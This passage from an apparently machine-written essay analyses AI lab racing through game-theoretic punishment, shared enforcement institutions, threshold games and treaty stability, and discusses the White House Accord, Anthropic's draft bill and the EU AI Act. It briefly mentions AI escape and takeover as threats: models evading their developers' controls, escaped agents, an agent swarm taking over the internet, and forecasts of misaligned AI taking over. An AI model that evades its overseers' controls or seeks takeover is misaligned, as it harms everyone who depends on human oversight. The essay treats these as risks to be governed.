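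A punisher has more reason to act if it gains something for itself. In simulations by Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Egoistic punishment outcompetes altruistic punishment in the spatial public goods game*, some players punish defectors to recover what they lost to them. But a private gain can make punishment look like self-interest. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* describes an experiment with 950 people. One player could keep $20 or split it with a second, and a third could deduct $5 or $10 from the first player's money. In some conditions, the first player knew that the third would earn a bonus for punishing. The bonus made cooperation less stable. Labs always face this problem, because anything that slows one of them helps its competitors.

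### When some players are out of reach

In experiments by Fehr and Gächter and by Herrmann and colleagues, everyone in a group could see what the others had contributed and punish any of them. In an experiment published in 2012 by Jeffrey Carpenter, Shachar Kariv and Andrew Schotter, people could monitor and punish only those they were linked to, and behaviour differed from one incomplete network to another. Andreas Leibbrandt and colleagues found in 2015 that contributions depended more on how punishment links were arranged than on how much punishment players could inflict.

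In the four-player game, cancelling the gain from withholding always takes four tokens. Missing links matter partly because they may leave fewer neighbours to pay for those tokens.

| Who can punish whom | Fewest possible punishers of any player | Tokens each must spend |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone can punish everyone | 3 | 1.3 |
| Ring | 2 | 2 |
| Line, or star with one hub | 1 | 4 |
| One player is beyond everyone's reach | 0 | No amount is enough |

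If nobody will spend more than two tokens, the threat deters everyone in the first two networks. In a line it fails to deter the players at the ends, and in a star it deters only the hub. Cooperation can survive one undeterred player, because the other three still earn 24 each by contributing, compared with 20 if all contributions stop. With two such players, the remaining two earn only 16 each by contributing and would do better to stop.

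The sanction network among American developers resembles a star whose links run outwards from the government. If the government builds frontier AI, only other states can punish it.

### Slowing an unsafe rival

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) added peer punishment to the race game. A punisher always plays SAFE and slows down any rival that has played UNSAFE, which also slows the punisher. The model has no regulator, so the safe developers do the punishing themselves, for example by reporting misconduct to the authorities or the press, or by refusing to collaborate.

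Suppose that a sanction costs both sides the same amount of speed. With the early-race numbers used above, an UNSAFE lab moves at 1.5 and a SAFE one at 1. If each loses 0.5, the UNSAFE lab still wins, but it takes about 100 rounds instead of 67, so the prize is worth about 100 per round to it instead of 150. When the prize is large, punishers have the advantage over UNSAFE developers in a population that copies success if the disaster probability exceeds

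1 − 1/(*s* + 2*W*/*r*),

where *r* is the number of rounds that the slowed race lasts. The table compares this threshold with the one for a forward-looking lab that is deciding whether to race past a SAFE rival it expects to punish it. Both columns assume that nobody exposes unsafe work.

| Speed each side loses | Punishers have the advantage above | A forward-looking lab prefers SAFE above |
|---|---|---|
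| 0 | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 51% |
| 1.0 | 60% | 6% |
| 1.5 | 33% | Any probability |

Harsh sanctions therefore help even when they slow the punisher as much as the target. In ordinary social dilemmas, Han and colleagues note, punishment promotes cooperation only if it hurts the target much more than the punisher. But under the harshest sanctions in the table, the punisher stops making progress at a loss of 1.0, and neither lab ever finishes at 1.5.

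A forward-looking lab would also ask whether its rival would carry out the threat to punish it. Han and colleagues' punishers never race, but a real lab could respond to an UNSAFE rival by playing UNSAFE too. At a disaster probability of 0.5, playing UNSAFE would earn it more than 38 per round, while staying SAFE and imposing a sanction that costs each side 0.5 would earn it less than 1. The threat is therefore credible only if the punishing lab has committed itself in advance or has some other reason to avoid racing.

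The threat becomes much more credible when punishing a rival barely slows the punisher. If the punisher gives up 0.2 of its own speed to take 1.0 from the rival, it moves at 0.8 and the rival at 0.5. The punisher then wins the whole prize after about 125 rounds, which is worth 80 per round, compared with 50 from sharing the prize with another SAFE lab. Because the lab gains more from punishing an unsafe rival than from sharing with a safe one, it has a reason to accuse a careful rival of being unsafe. Han and colleagues acknowledge that developers may slow competitors for bad reasons, for example through cyberattacks, but they model only sanctions against UNSAFE play.

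When the disaster probability is below 33%, developers as a group earn more if they all play UNSAFE. Punishers can still spread in this range if their sanctions burden them little and hurt the target a lot, because they then win races. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, a term that again relies on the assumption that a disaster hurts only the developer that caused it.

Han and colleagues also tried rewards, in which SAFE developers give up some speed to help other SAFE developers go faster. Rewards improve on playing SAFE without them only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. If the recipient gains 1.0 and the giver loses 0.5, the threshold in the copying population falls from 78% to 67%. Developers who accept help without giving any do better than those who give it, so rewarders stay rare. They still make it easier for other SAFE developers to spread.

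Rewards didn't cause over-regulation, so Han and colleagues consider them the safer choice when the level of risk is unknown. They prefer sanctions when the risk is clearly high. However, rewards in this model speed up the recipient's development. If a disaster could harm everyone, a lab would need to be confident that its partner's precautions worked before helping it build more powerful AI sooner.

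### The sanctions available to labs and states

The sanctions that real developers can use differ in who pays for them, who else they hurt and how the target can respond.

| Sanction | Who pays | Who else it may hurt | Likely retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public criticism | The critic, usually a little | Other labs, if the public stops trusting all of them | Criticism in return |
| Withholding shared findings | The lab that withholds, if it loses a partner | Anyone harmed by an accident the findings could have prevented | The target withholds its own findings |
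| Refusing access or supply | The supplier, through lost sales | The target's customers | Refusal in return, or a move to another supplier |
| Export controls | Exporting companies | Careful developers in the target country | Trade restrictions by the other state |
| Sabotage or the threat of it | The attacking state | People who rely on the damaged systems | Sabotage in return, or military escalation |

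Public criticism is the easiest sanction for a lab to use, but it has little effect in an early race unless it leads a government or a major supplier to act. Outsiders may also discount the criticism because the critic benefits when customers leave its competitor.

Withholding findings works best when the findings are commercially useful and have little effect on safety. A lab that refuses to share a faster way of running models costs its rival money, but refusing to share a way of detecting dangerous behaviour may increase a danger that the lab itself also faces.

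Refusing access or supply can do much more damage to a lab that relies on a competitor for computing power or models. But the supplier gives up revenue while every other lab benefits from the target's improved conduct, which is second-order free riding again. Several suppliers could share the cost by refusing together, but that might break competition law.

Export controls reach developers that foreign labs cannot punish, and the exporting companies bear much of the cost. A government could offer to relax the controls for developers that accept safety inspections. The offer would have to be believable, because a developer that expects the controls to stay in place either way has no reason to accept.

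The most extreme sanction is an attack on a rival's AI project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and escalating to strikes on data centres if necessary. Because each state expects this response, none should make the attempt. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine under which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed.

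Sabotage has to be reliable to deter a state from pursuing a project with a very large prize. Suppose the project would certainly succeed if left alone, and sabotage would cost the state only what it had spent. If success is worth three times that spending, sabotage must have more than a two-thirds chance of working to deter the state. If success is worth ten times the spending, the chance must exceed 90%. The state can lower that chance by hiding the project or copying it to several sites. Rivals also have to find the project in time, so the monitoring lag matters as well.

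The threatened state must also believe that its rival would rather attack than come second. That is plausible if the rival expects to be dominated permanently, but less so if it expects to catch up within a year and fears a war. Uncertainty about whether the rival would attack could lead either side to miscalculate, especially if a state mistakes an ordinary data centre for a bid for dominance.

Even if the threat of sabotage works, it punishes a state for getting too far ahead, whether or not its project is careful. It could therefore discourage a sudden race for dominance while giving two evenly matched states little reason to make their models safer. Third countries that fear domination would also benefit from successful sabotage, but each would prefer another state to carry it out and face the retaliation.

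## Punishment by a shared institution

Players who would each rather leave punishment to someone else can give money or authority to a common body before anyone defects, and that body then sanctions defectors on behalf of them all. This is called institutional punishment, or pool punishment, and a tax-funded police force is an example. The body can also sanction players who refuse to contribute to it, which makes second-order free riding unprofitable.

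### Paying before anyone defects

Suppose that in the four-player game with 20 tokens each, every player also pays a fee of 2 tokens into a fund, which can fine a player who breaks the rules 3 tokens for each token it holds. A player who neither contributes nor pays the fee gains 14 tokens, 12 from withholding its contribution and 2 from skipping the fee. But the other three players' fees total 6 tokens, enough to fine that player 18, so it does better to comply. A player who contributes but skips the fee gains only 2 tokens and risks the same fine. If everyone complies, each player ends the round with 30 tokens, compared with 32 in a group that needs no enforcement and 20 in a group where nobody contributes.

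The fund works only if enough players support it. If two players refuse to contribute or pay, the other two have put in only 4 tokens. That is enough to take 12 tokens from one refuser or 6 from each, which is less than the 14 each saves by refusing.

Toshio Yamagishi tested whether people would pay for enforcement in *The Provision of a Sanctioning System as a Public Good* (1986). In 48 groups of four, people decided how much to give to a common good, and some groups also had a fund that reduced the earnings of whoever gave least. People who distrusted others gave less to the common good than trusting people did when there was no fund, but they paid more into the fund when there was one. Labs and governments that don't trust one another might also have more reason to pay for enforcement.

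In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach had 84 participants choose, before each of 30 rounds, between a group without sanctions and one whose members could reward and punish each other. About a third chose the sanctioning group at first. By the end, nearly everyone had moved there and was contributing almost everything, while contributions in the other group had collapsed.

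Members of the sanctioning group still punished one another directly, so the experiment shows that people came to accept that others could punish them, but not that they would fund a central body to do it. Members could also leave the free riders behind, which labs cannot do.

### When a fund replaces peer punishment

Karl Sigmund, Hannelore De Silva, Arne Traulsen and Christoph Hauert compared peer punishment with pool punishment in *Social Learning Promotes Institutions for Governing the Commons* (2010). Players in their model copy those who earn more, and can stay out of the game for a small fixed income. Peer punishers pay only when they punish someone, while pool punishers pay a fee before every round. Peer punishment did better when nobody punished second-order free riders, who contribute to the common good but not to punishment, while pool punishment prevailed when punishers also sanctioned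 them.

The difference comes from what players can see. If everyone contributes, peer punishers have nobody to punish, so nobody can tell them apart from contributors who would never punish. Those contributors can become more common unnoticed, until too few punishers remain to stop a defector. With a fund, players can see who hasn't paid into it before the round begins.

Traulsen, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski tested the model with people in *An Economic Experiment Reveals That Humans Prefer Pool Punishment to Maintain the Common Good* (2012). When the fund also punished cooperators who did not pay for it, most participants chose pool punishment, even though it cost them money in rounds when nobody defected. The experimenters ensured that the fund always imposed its fines, whereas labs and governments would have to build a body that does so reliably.

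Peer punishment is cheaper than a fund when breaches are rare. The fund in the example costs the group 8 tokens every round, while a breach under peer punishment costs the group 32 tokens, including the punishment. Even a fund that prevents every breach is therefore worth its cost only if breaches would otherwise occur in more than a quarter of rounds. Peer punishment costs nothing if the threat of it keeps everyone contributing.

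The possibility of a catastrophe makes a fund worthwhile at much lower rates of breach. If each breach also carried a 1% chance of a disaster costing the group 10,000 tokens, the average cost of a breach would rise from 32 to 132 tokens. The fund would then be worth its cost if, without it, breaches would happen in more than about 6% of rounds.

### Whether players create the body

In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Michael Kosfeld, Akira Okada and Arno Riedl (2009) asked whether people would set up an enforcement body themselves. In their experiment, players first said whether they were willing to join an organisation that would punish members who did not contribute fully. Those who were willing then decided whether to create it.

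In the four-player game, three contributors still earn more than they would without any cooperation, so three selfish players could form a cheap organisation even though the outsider would earn more than they did. Kosfeld and colleagues found that groups often formed organisations, which raised both contributions and earnings. But players were usually unwilling to form one if someone stayed outside and could free ride. Many preferred no organisation to one that would raise their own earnings but benefit a free rider more.

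The experimenters set the organisation's powers in advance, so members could not bargain for a weaker one. Labs can bargain for a weaker institution because they negotiate with governments over the size of penalties, the choice of inspectors and the definition of a breach.

### How large a penalty has to be

A penalty deters a self-interested lab when

*pF* > *G*,

where *p* is the chance that the body detects and punishes a breach, *F* is the penalty and *G* is what the lab gains from the breach.

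The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for companies that provide general-purpose AI models. For a lab with revenue of about $50 billion a year, the maximum is $1.5 billion.

| Chance of detection | Largest gain the fine could deter | Equivalent in days of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $150 million | 1.1 |
| 50% | $750 million | 5.5 |
| 100% | $1.5 billion | 11 |

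Suppose that skipping a safety test lets this lab release a model two months early, and that the model adds 20% to its revenue. The extra sales come to about $1.7 billion. At a 50% chance of detection, the maximum fine would fail to deter the lab if it kept more than 45% of those sales as profit. If the chance of detection were 10%, that threshold would be 9%.

These figures assume that the lab keeps its gain even when the regulator catches it. If the regulator could also take back the gain, the lab would profit only if it escaped detection, and the condition would become *pF* > (1 − *p*)*G*. The same fine could then deter gains of up to $167 million at a 10% chance of detection and $1.5 billion at 50%.

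A fine based on turnover deters even less when the prize is much larger than current sales. In the early race described above, with a disaster probability of 0.5, an UNSAFE lab facing a SAFE rival earns 75.6 per round, compared with 51 for playing SAFE. Even if detection were certain, a fine of 3% of everything the lab wins would lower its payoff only to 73.3. A penalty that took all its winnings would deter it only if the chance of detection were above about 33%.

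Excluding a lab from a market can penalize it much more than a fine would. If Europe supplied a fifth of a lab's $50 billion in annual sales, a year's exclusion would cost it $10 billion in sales. If all of those lost sales were profit, the threat of exclusion could deter a breach worth up to $1 billion at a 10% chance of detection, or up to $5 billion at a 50% chance.

A penalty imposed only after a catastrophe may come too late, because a lab that has lost everything cannot pay it. The institution therefore has to punish carelessness before it causes harm, which requires knowing what happens inside the lab.

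### The White House Accord

Six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

Each company promised four layers of control, and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* gives the wording. First, the company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. Second, an internal team checks that the monitoring works. Third, an independent auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. Fourth, an independent board committee receives the reports.

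The signatories later agreed on dates, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and it aims to convene the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

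Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the government announced no means of enforcing it. When Trump listed agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA but not the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers with false promises.

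With no formal penalty, *F* is only the embarrassment of breaking a public promise, so better detection adds little deterrence. The accord covers training, where a rival would most like to hide a breach, but Gan notes that it does not require companies to publish audit results. A lab whose restraint depends on its rivals' conduct may therefore learn nothing from their audits.

### Proposals for an American law

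Amodei set out five principles for legislation in November: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside labs, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building its own successors without people), and pacing the frontier. The government could block risky training, and a lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

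The plan's chances depend on Congress. The Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and their leaders have called for a law on AI. But Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the White House may respond coolly.

Anthropic had already circulated a narrower draft bill, which Politico published in October. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment. A judge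 in Washington would decide whether to halt a model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

The power to block a model can prevent harm without deterring carelessness. Suppose that when a judge blocks a careless lab's model, the lab loses only the time it takes to fix the model, which a careful lab would have spent anyway. The lab is then better off being careless if the evaluators miss the problem, and no worse off if they find it. To deter carelessness, the law would have to add a penalty, such as a fine or a longer wait.

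### The EU's powers

The AI Act gives the European Commission more power than the accord gives anyone. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and fine providers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The strictest duties apply to the most capable models, and the law covers foreign companies that offer their models in the EU.

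The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it is unclear how far the Act covers a lab that keeps a dangerous model for its own use. This is the Act's weakest area and, given the monitoring lags discussed earlier, also the one where the need is greatest.

| Design | Who pays | What it observes | What it can impose | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
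| White House Accord | Each company, for its own controls and auditor | Safety controls during training and deployment | Nothing | The six signatories |
| Amodei's November plan | Labs, through assessments and delays, and the government as enforcer | Risks, test results and work inside labs | Blocks on risky training and limits on speed | Frontier labs under American law |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Labs may pay the evaluators | Periodic evaluations of labs and their models | A court order blocking a model's release or use | Frontier labs under American law |
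| EU AI Act | The EU pays for enforcement, and labs pay to comply | Documents, reported incidents and the models themselves | Fines, restrictions, withdrawal and recall | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU |

Only Amodei's plan would directly limit how fast labs develop AI. Only the EU's system is already law.

### Audits without a speed limit

Gan applied the model of computing and delay described above to the accord and found that the accord would not slow the race. Each lab would still decide how much of its computing to spend on capability research, and would gain as much as before from arriving early. A racing lab would therefore still demand an 8.3% reduction in cumulative hazard before accepting a month's delay. Writing the four layers of control into law would not change this, because each lab could still choose its speed.

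Audits could still lower the danger by making labs do more safety work. Gan tested this by requiring every lab to spend a larger share of its computing on safety.

| Computing spent on safety | Computing racing labs spend on capability research | Chance of catastrophe in a race | Chance under a common rule on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

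More safety work makes the race less dangerous, but labs respond by going faster. When safety knowledge builds up more quickly, another month of waiting removes less danger, so labs accept less delay. Gan found that labs also raced faster when safety research became more productive rather than more plentiful, which offset between 26% and 34% of the safety gain.

The model may exaggerate this response. Labs that use 25% of their computing for safety and 75% for capability research have none left to serve customers. The labs in Gan's model accept this because their payoffs do not include revenue from customers during the takeoff, but a real lab needs that revenue to pay for its computing.

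The conclusion about speed also follows almost directly from Gan's assumption that an audit affects only safety work and can never delay a lab. If an auditor's report led a regulator to hold back a model until the lab had fixed it, careless labs would arrive later and lose some of the advantage of racing. The accord gives auditors no such power, so Gan's result describes it fairly. The result applies less well to the EU's powers or to Anthropic's bill, which could keep an unsafe model off the market.

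A voluntary promise about speed would not solve the problem in this model either. Suppose one of three labs cuts its capability research to 0.06% of computing, the level under the common rule. Its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This drop is 27% of the reduction all three labs would achieve by following the rule. If all three promised to follow it but faced no penalty for breaking the promise, each would gain by breaking it.

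### Regulatory capture

If an institution is strong enough to control labs, the labs have a reason to influence it. Regulatory capture happens when a regulator serves the companies it oversees, for example by writing rules that only the largest of them can afford to follow. When lab leaders endorsed a slower pace in September, the former Trump official David Sacks challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. Sacks wrote that if they didn't, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

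Anthropic has since delayed its pretraining and admitted outside evaluators, though no law required it to, which partly answers the challenge. A company looking only for an advantage over smaller competitors would have little reason to let its largest competitors gain six weeks on it. Rules that apply only to frontier labs would also spare small companies most of the burden.

Labs can also capture a regulator by keeping it weak, and Anthropic's draft bill gives critics more reason to worry about this. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which is already before Congress, and argues that it could make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety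 backlash*).

The draft would also override some state laws, which matters because several independent enforcers are harder to capture than one. If a state and the federal government each have an independent 30% chance of detecting a breach, the chance that at least one detects it is 51%. Without the state, that chance falls to 30%, and nobody is left to act if the federal regulator becomes too friendly with the labs. The labs reply that conflicting rules raise their costs without making anyone safer. Congress could address that concern by setting a common minimum standard that several governments enforce.

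### What auditors gain by looking closely

If a lab chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor may have little reason to find a problem, because being strict risks losing the client. Anthropic's draft bill would forbid payments that depend on an evaluation's results, but an auditor might still hope for repeat business.

In *Both eyes open* (2023), Bova and colleagues studied a different arrangement, a regulatory market, in which the government sets safety goals and private regulators compete to check whether AI companies meet them. The government can pay regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. It can also use a "vigilant incentive", paying every regulator in advance and taking the money back if it discovers that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour.

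A bounty can fail because companies adapt to the regulator they face. Suppose careful inspection costs a regulator 2 and the bounty is 20. If a company behaves safely only under careful inspection, a careful regulator finds no violations, so it collects no bounty and loses 2. A careless regulator doesn't notice that the company is unsafe, so it earns 0. The careless regulator therefore does better than the careful one, and the company remains unsafe.

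Now suppose the government pays each regulator 20 in advance and has a 50% chance of discovering what a careless one missed. A careful regulator ends with 18 and a careless one with an average of 10. Careful inspection is the better choice if the government's chance of discovery is above 10%.

The government therefore needs a way to check the companies itself, as *Both eyes open* acknowledges. It could send its own evaluators to retest a random sample of models that private auditors have passed. At a 10% threshold, the sample could be small. But the government would need evaluators who can find what a private auditor missed, and the labs compete to hire the same people.

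The accord's auditors have neither incentive. The companies hire them, and the accord includes no public payment that an auditor would lose by missing a danger. An auditor's reputation gives it some reason to be careful, but only if outsiders eventually learn what the auditor missed.

### When the risk is low

Like peer punishers, a shared institution can over-regulate. In the early race with a disaster probability of 0.1, a penalty that forced two UNSAFE labs to play SAFE would lower their payoffs by 26%. A regulator that cannot tell a disaster probability of 0.1 from one of 0.5 might therefore do harm by punishing every risk-taker.

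In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), Han and colleagues propose letting developers choose whether to make a binding agreement to act safely. Either their peers or an institution then punishes only those who sign the agreement and break it. They found that this produced the better outcome for society throughout the early race, at both low and high risk.

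The payoffs given earlier show how this can work for two labs. Suppose each can sign a pledge to play SAFE, which takes effect only if both sign. At a disaster probability of 0.5, two labs without a pledge play UNSAFE and earn 38.3 each, while two labs that keep a pledge earn 51 each, so both have a reason to sign. Once they have signed, either could gain 24.6 per round by breaking the pledge. If violations have a 50% chance of being detected, the penalty must exceed 49.2 per round to deter them. At a disaster probability of 0.1, both labs decline to sign and continue to earn 68.9 each.

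Joining the accord is voluntary, as in this arrangement, but the accord has no sanctions. Congress could add them without ordering every developer to sign, for example by fining a signatory that misleads its auditor or misses a deadline. Companies might then refuse to sign, since they risk only embarrassment under the present terms. The pledge in the example avoids this because a lab that refuses to sign loses its rival's restraint. The accord offers no such incentive, since none of the companies agreed to slow down.

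Voluntary pledges are less suitable when a disaster would hurt people outside the race, because labs deciding whether to sign may consider only their own payoffs. A government could require a minimum level of safety for such dangers, including escaped agents and biological weapons, and let developers make their own enforceable agreements about risks that fall mainly on themselves.

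## Thresholds, partial agreements and who must take part

The penalties discussed so far come from rivals or an institution, but a catastrophe can also act as a penalty. If all players know how much safety work the group needs and that falling short would ruin everyone, a player that withholds its share may ruin itself. Contributing can then be a Nash equilibrium even without enforcement.

### Paying to avoid a disaster

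In 2008, Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested this idea with 30 groups of six students. Each student started with €40 and paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept the money they had not paid in. If it fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing that money, depending on the group.

An equal share of the target is €20. If the risk is 90% and five of the players pay their share, the sixth keeps €20 by paying too. By paying nothing, it has only a 10% chance of keeping €40, which is worth €4 on average, so it does better to pay. But if the other five pay nothing, the sixth cannot reach €120 alone and does best to pay nothing as well, so the threshold turns the public goods game into a kind of stag hunt.

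| Chance of loss if the group falls short | Average earnings if nobody pays | Earnings if everyone pays €20 | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

At a 10% risk, groups earned more on average by accepting the risk than by paying to remove it, and at 50% the two options earned the same. Removing the risk was clearly worth the money only at 90%, and half the groups still failed to do it. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a 2018 study, repeated the 90% version and added groups whose members started with different amounts, from €20 to €60.

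The break-even risk is the cost of prevention divided by what a player stands to lose, here 20/40. A lab that gave up a tenth of its value to prevent a disaster would therefore come out ahead if the risk exceeded 10%, provided enough other labs also contributed.

### Rich and poor players

Real developers start from unequal positions. In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) gave 240 students the same task with a 50% risk, but a computer made everyone's payments for the first three rounds. In equal groups, it paid €2 a round for each player. In unequal groups, it paid €4 a round for three players and nothing for the other three, so the "poor" players had €28 left and the "rich" had €40 when they began to choose for themselves. In half the groups of each kind, players could also make non-binding pledges, after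 the third and seventh rounds, about how much they planned to pay.

| Groups | Reached the target without pledges | Reached the target with pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The equal groups without pledges did better than Milinski's groups at the same risk, perhaps because each player had already paid €6. Each could then pay another €14 and keep €20, or stop and keep €17 on average. The effect of pledges is less certain than the table suggests. With only ten groups of each kind, even the rise from two successes to six is not significant at the usual 5% level (*p* = 0.085).

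Rich players paid more in groups that succeeded than in groups that failed. In the first round they controlled, they paid an average of €3.17 in successful groups and €2.06 in failing ones. By the end, rich and poor players in successful groups had paid about €20 each. In failing groups, the poor had paid €18.17 and the rich only €12.83. Afterwards, 90% of the poor players but only 62% of the rich agreed that the rich should pay more.

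A developer with a lead resembles a rich player, since it can give up some time and still be ahead. If labs behave like these students, followers will look for early restraint from the leader before holding back themselves. Talking may not win over every follower. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) reports an experiment in which communication improved results but had no effect on committed free riders.

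### When nobody knows where the threshold is

All these students knew that they needed exactly €120. In 2012, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found that players still cooperate when they don't know how bad a disaster would be, but that cooperation collapses when they don't know how much they must do to prevent it. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), they calculated how uncertain that required amount can be before cooperation collapses.

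In their game, ten players could each buy ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each player. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, everyone lost €15. The threshold averaged 150 chips, so each player had to buy about five expensive ones. In some groups, players knew only a range for the threshold, with every value in it equally likely.

Suppose the range is *w* chips wide and the other players have already brought the total into it. One more chip lowers the chance of disaster by 1/*w*, which is worth 15/*w* to the buyer. An expensive chip costs €1 and returns €0.05, so buying it is worthwhile only if 15/*w* is at least 0.95, or

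*w* ≤ 15/0.95 = 15.8.

Full cooperation is an equilibrium in a narrower range. In a wider range, each player does better by letting the others contribute, although all ten would gain if everyone contributed.

| Threshold | Width of range | Result in ten groups | Players who paid at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | Eight avoided disaster | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | Four avoided disaster for certain, and six had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
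| 140–160 | 20 | None avoided disaster | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | None avoided disaster | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | One lowered the risk by 7%, and the rest not at all | 18% |

Cooperation failed somewhere between widths of 10 and 20, as the calculation predicted. The last column also matters for agreements that rely on promises, because players mostly kept their pledges when it was in their interest and broke them otherwise.

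Players might recover if they learned more as the danger approached. Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, told groups of six that the threshold lay somewhere between $0 and $240. Halfway through the ten rounds, some groups learned that it lay between $84 and $156, and others that it lay between $108 and $132. The narrow warning raised average contributions from $101 to $124, while the wide one had no significant effect. A group that paid the average amount had about a 68% chance of avoiding disaster after the narrow warning, 42% with no warning, and 35% after the wide one. The wide warning left groups worse off than no warning because it ruled out low thresholds but contributions did not rise much.

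### Which case AI resembles

AI developers disagree about how large the danger is. Besides the researchers' earlier medians of 5 to 10%, Gan cites a forecasting group's estimate of a 25% chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100, and an estimate of 75% if development is rapid and almost no effort goes into safety. These figures describe different events, so the real disagreement may be smaller, but it is still large enough to matter.

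The 2012 finding that uncertainty about the loss does no harm gives little reassurance about labs, because the players shared the same information about the loss, while labs hold conflicting beliefs. A player in Barrett and Dannenberg's game who expected to lose €5 instead of €15 would buy expensive chips only if the threshold range were narrower than about 5. In the 145–155 version, they would free ride even while the others paid. The others could buy extra chips to compensate, but labs cannot compensate for a rival's carelessness if the rival's own model causes the disaster.

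No one knows how capable a model has to be before it becomes catastrophic. Suppose a disaster will happen at one of the next 100 steps in capability, each equally likely. The next step then carries a 1% risk, and a lab will take it if the gain is worth more than 1% of what the lab would lose in a disaster. If researchers could narrow the range to the next ten steps, the next one would carry a 10% risk and would have to be worth ten times as much. In Gan's model, danger grows with capability and there is no threshold. For a lab deciding on its next step, this is much like having a threshold it cannot locate, because each step adds a little risk in both cases.

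AI therefore seems closest to the version with a range of 100–200, in which almost no group achieved anything. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model gives more reason for hope, partly because both firms in it know the safety threshold.

An incident such as the attack on Hugging Face could serve as a warning, but only if it greatly narrowed developers' estimates. Amodei's view that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months would give developers a shared, fairly narrow range for one specific danger if they all accepted it, but not if only one lab did.

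Labs can also agree on thresholds of their own, such as the levels of dangerous capability in their safety frameworks, so that each knows what to expect of the others. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which an intermediate target halfway through the game modestly improved a group's chance of reaching the final target. But passing an agreed level need not cause a disaster, so the level won't deter labs unless those that pass it face some other consequence. Barrett and Dannenberg draw the same conclusion about the climate. They argue that countries need enforcement when nobody can locate the threshold, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

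### How large a voluntary agreement can be

No authority can make a state join a treaty, so a treaty lasts only if its members prefer to stay. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found that agreements meeting this condition achieve little when many countries share the resource.

For example, in the four-player game with 20 tokens each, the stable agreement has three members. Three players gain by contributing without the fourth, but two players contributing without the others do not. If one member left the group of three, the other two would stop contributing, so no member wants to leave. The fourth player has no incentive to join because it earns 12 more by staying out.

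With ten players, the size of the stable agreement depends on how much each token returns to every player.

| Return of one token to each player | Members of the stable agreement | Total gain it achieves | Total gain if all ten contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 3 | 180 | 600 |
| 0.15 | 7 | 70 | 100 |
| 0.11 | 10 | 20 | 20 |

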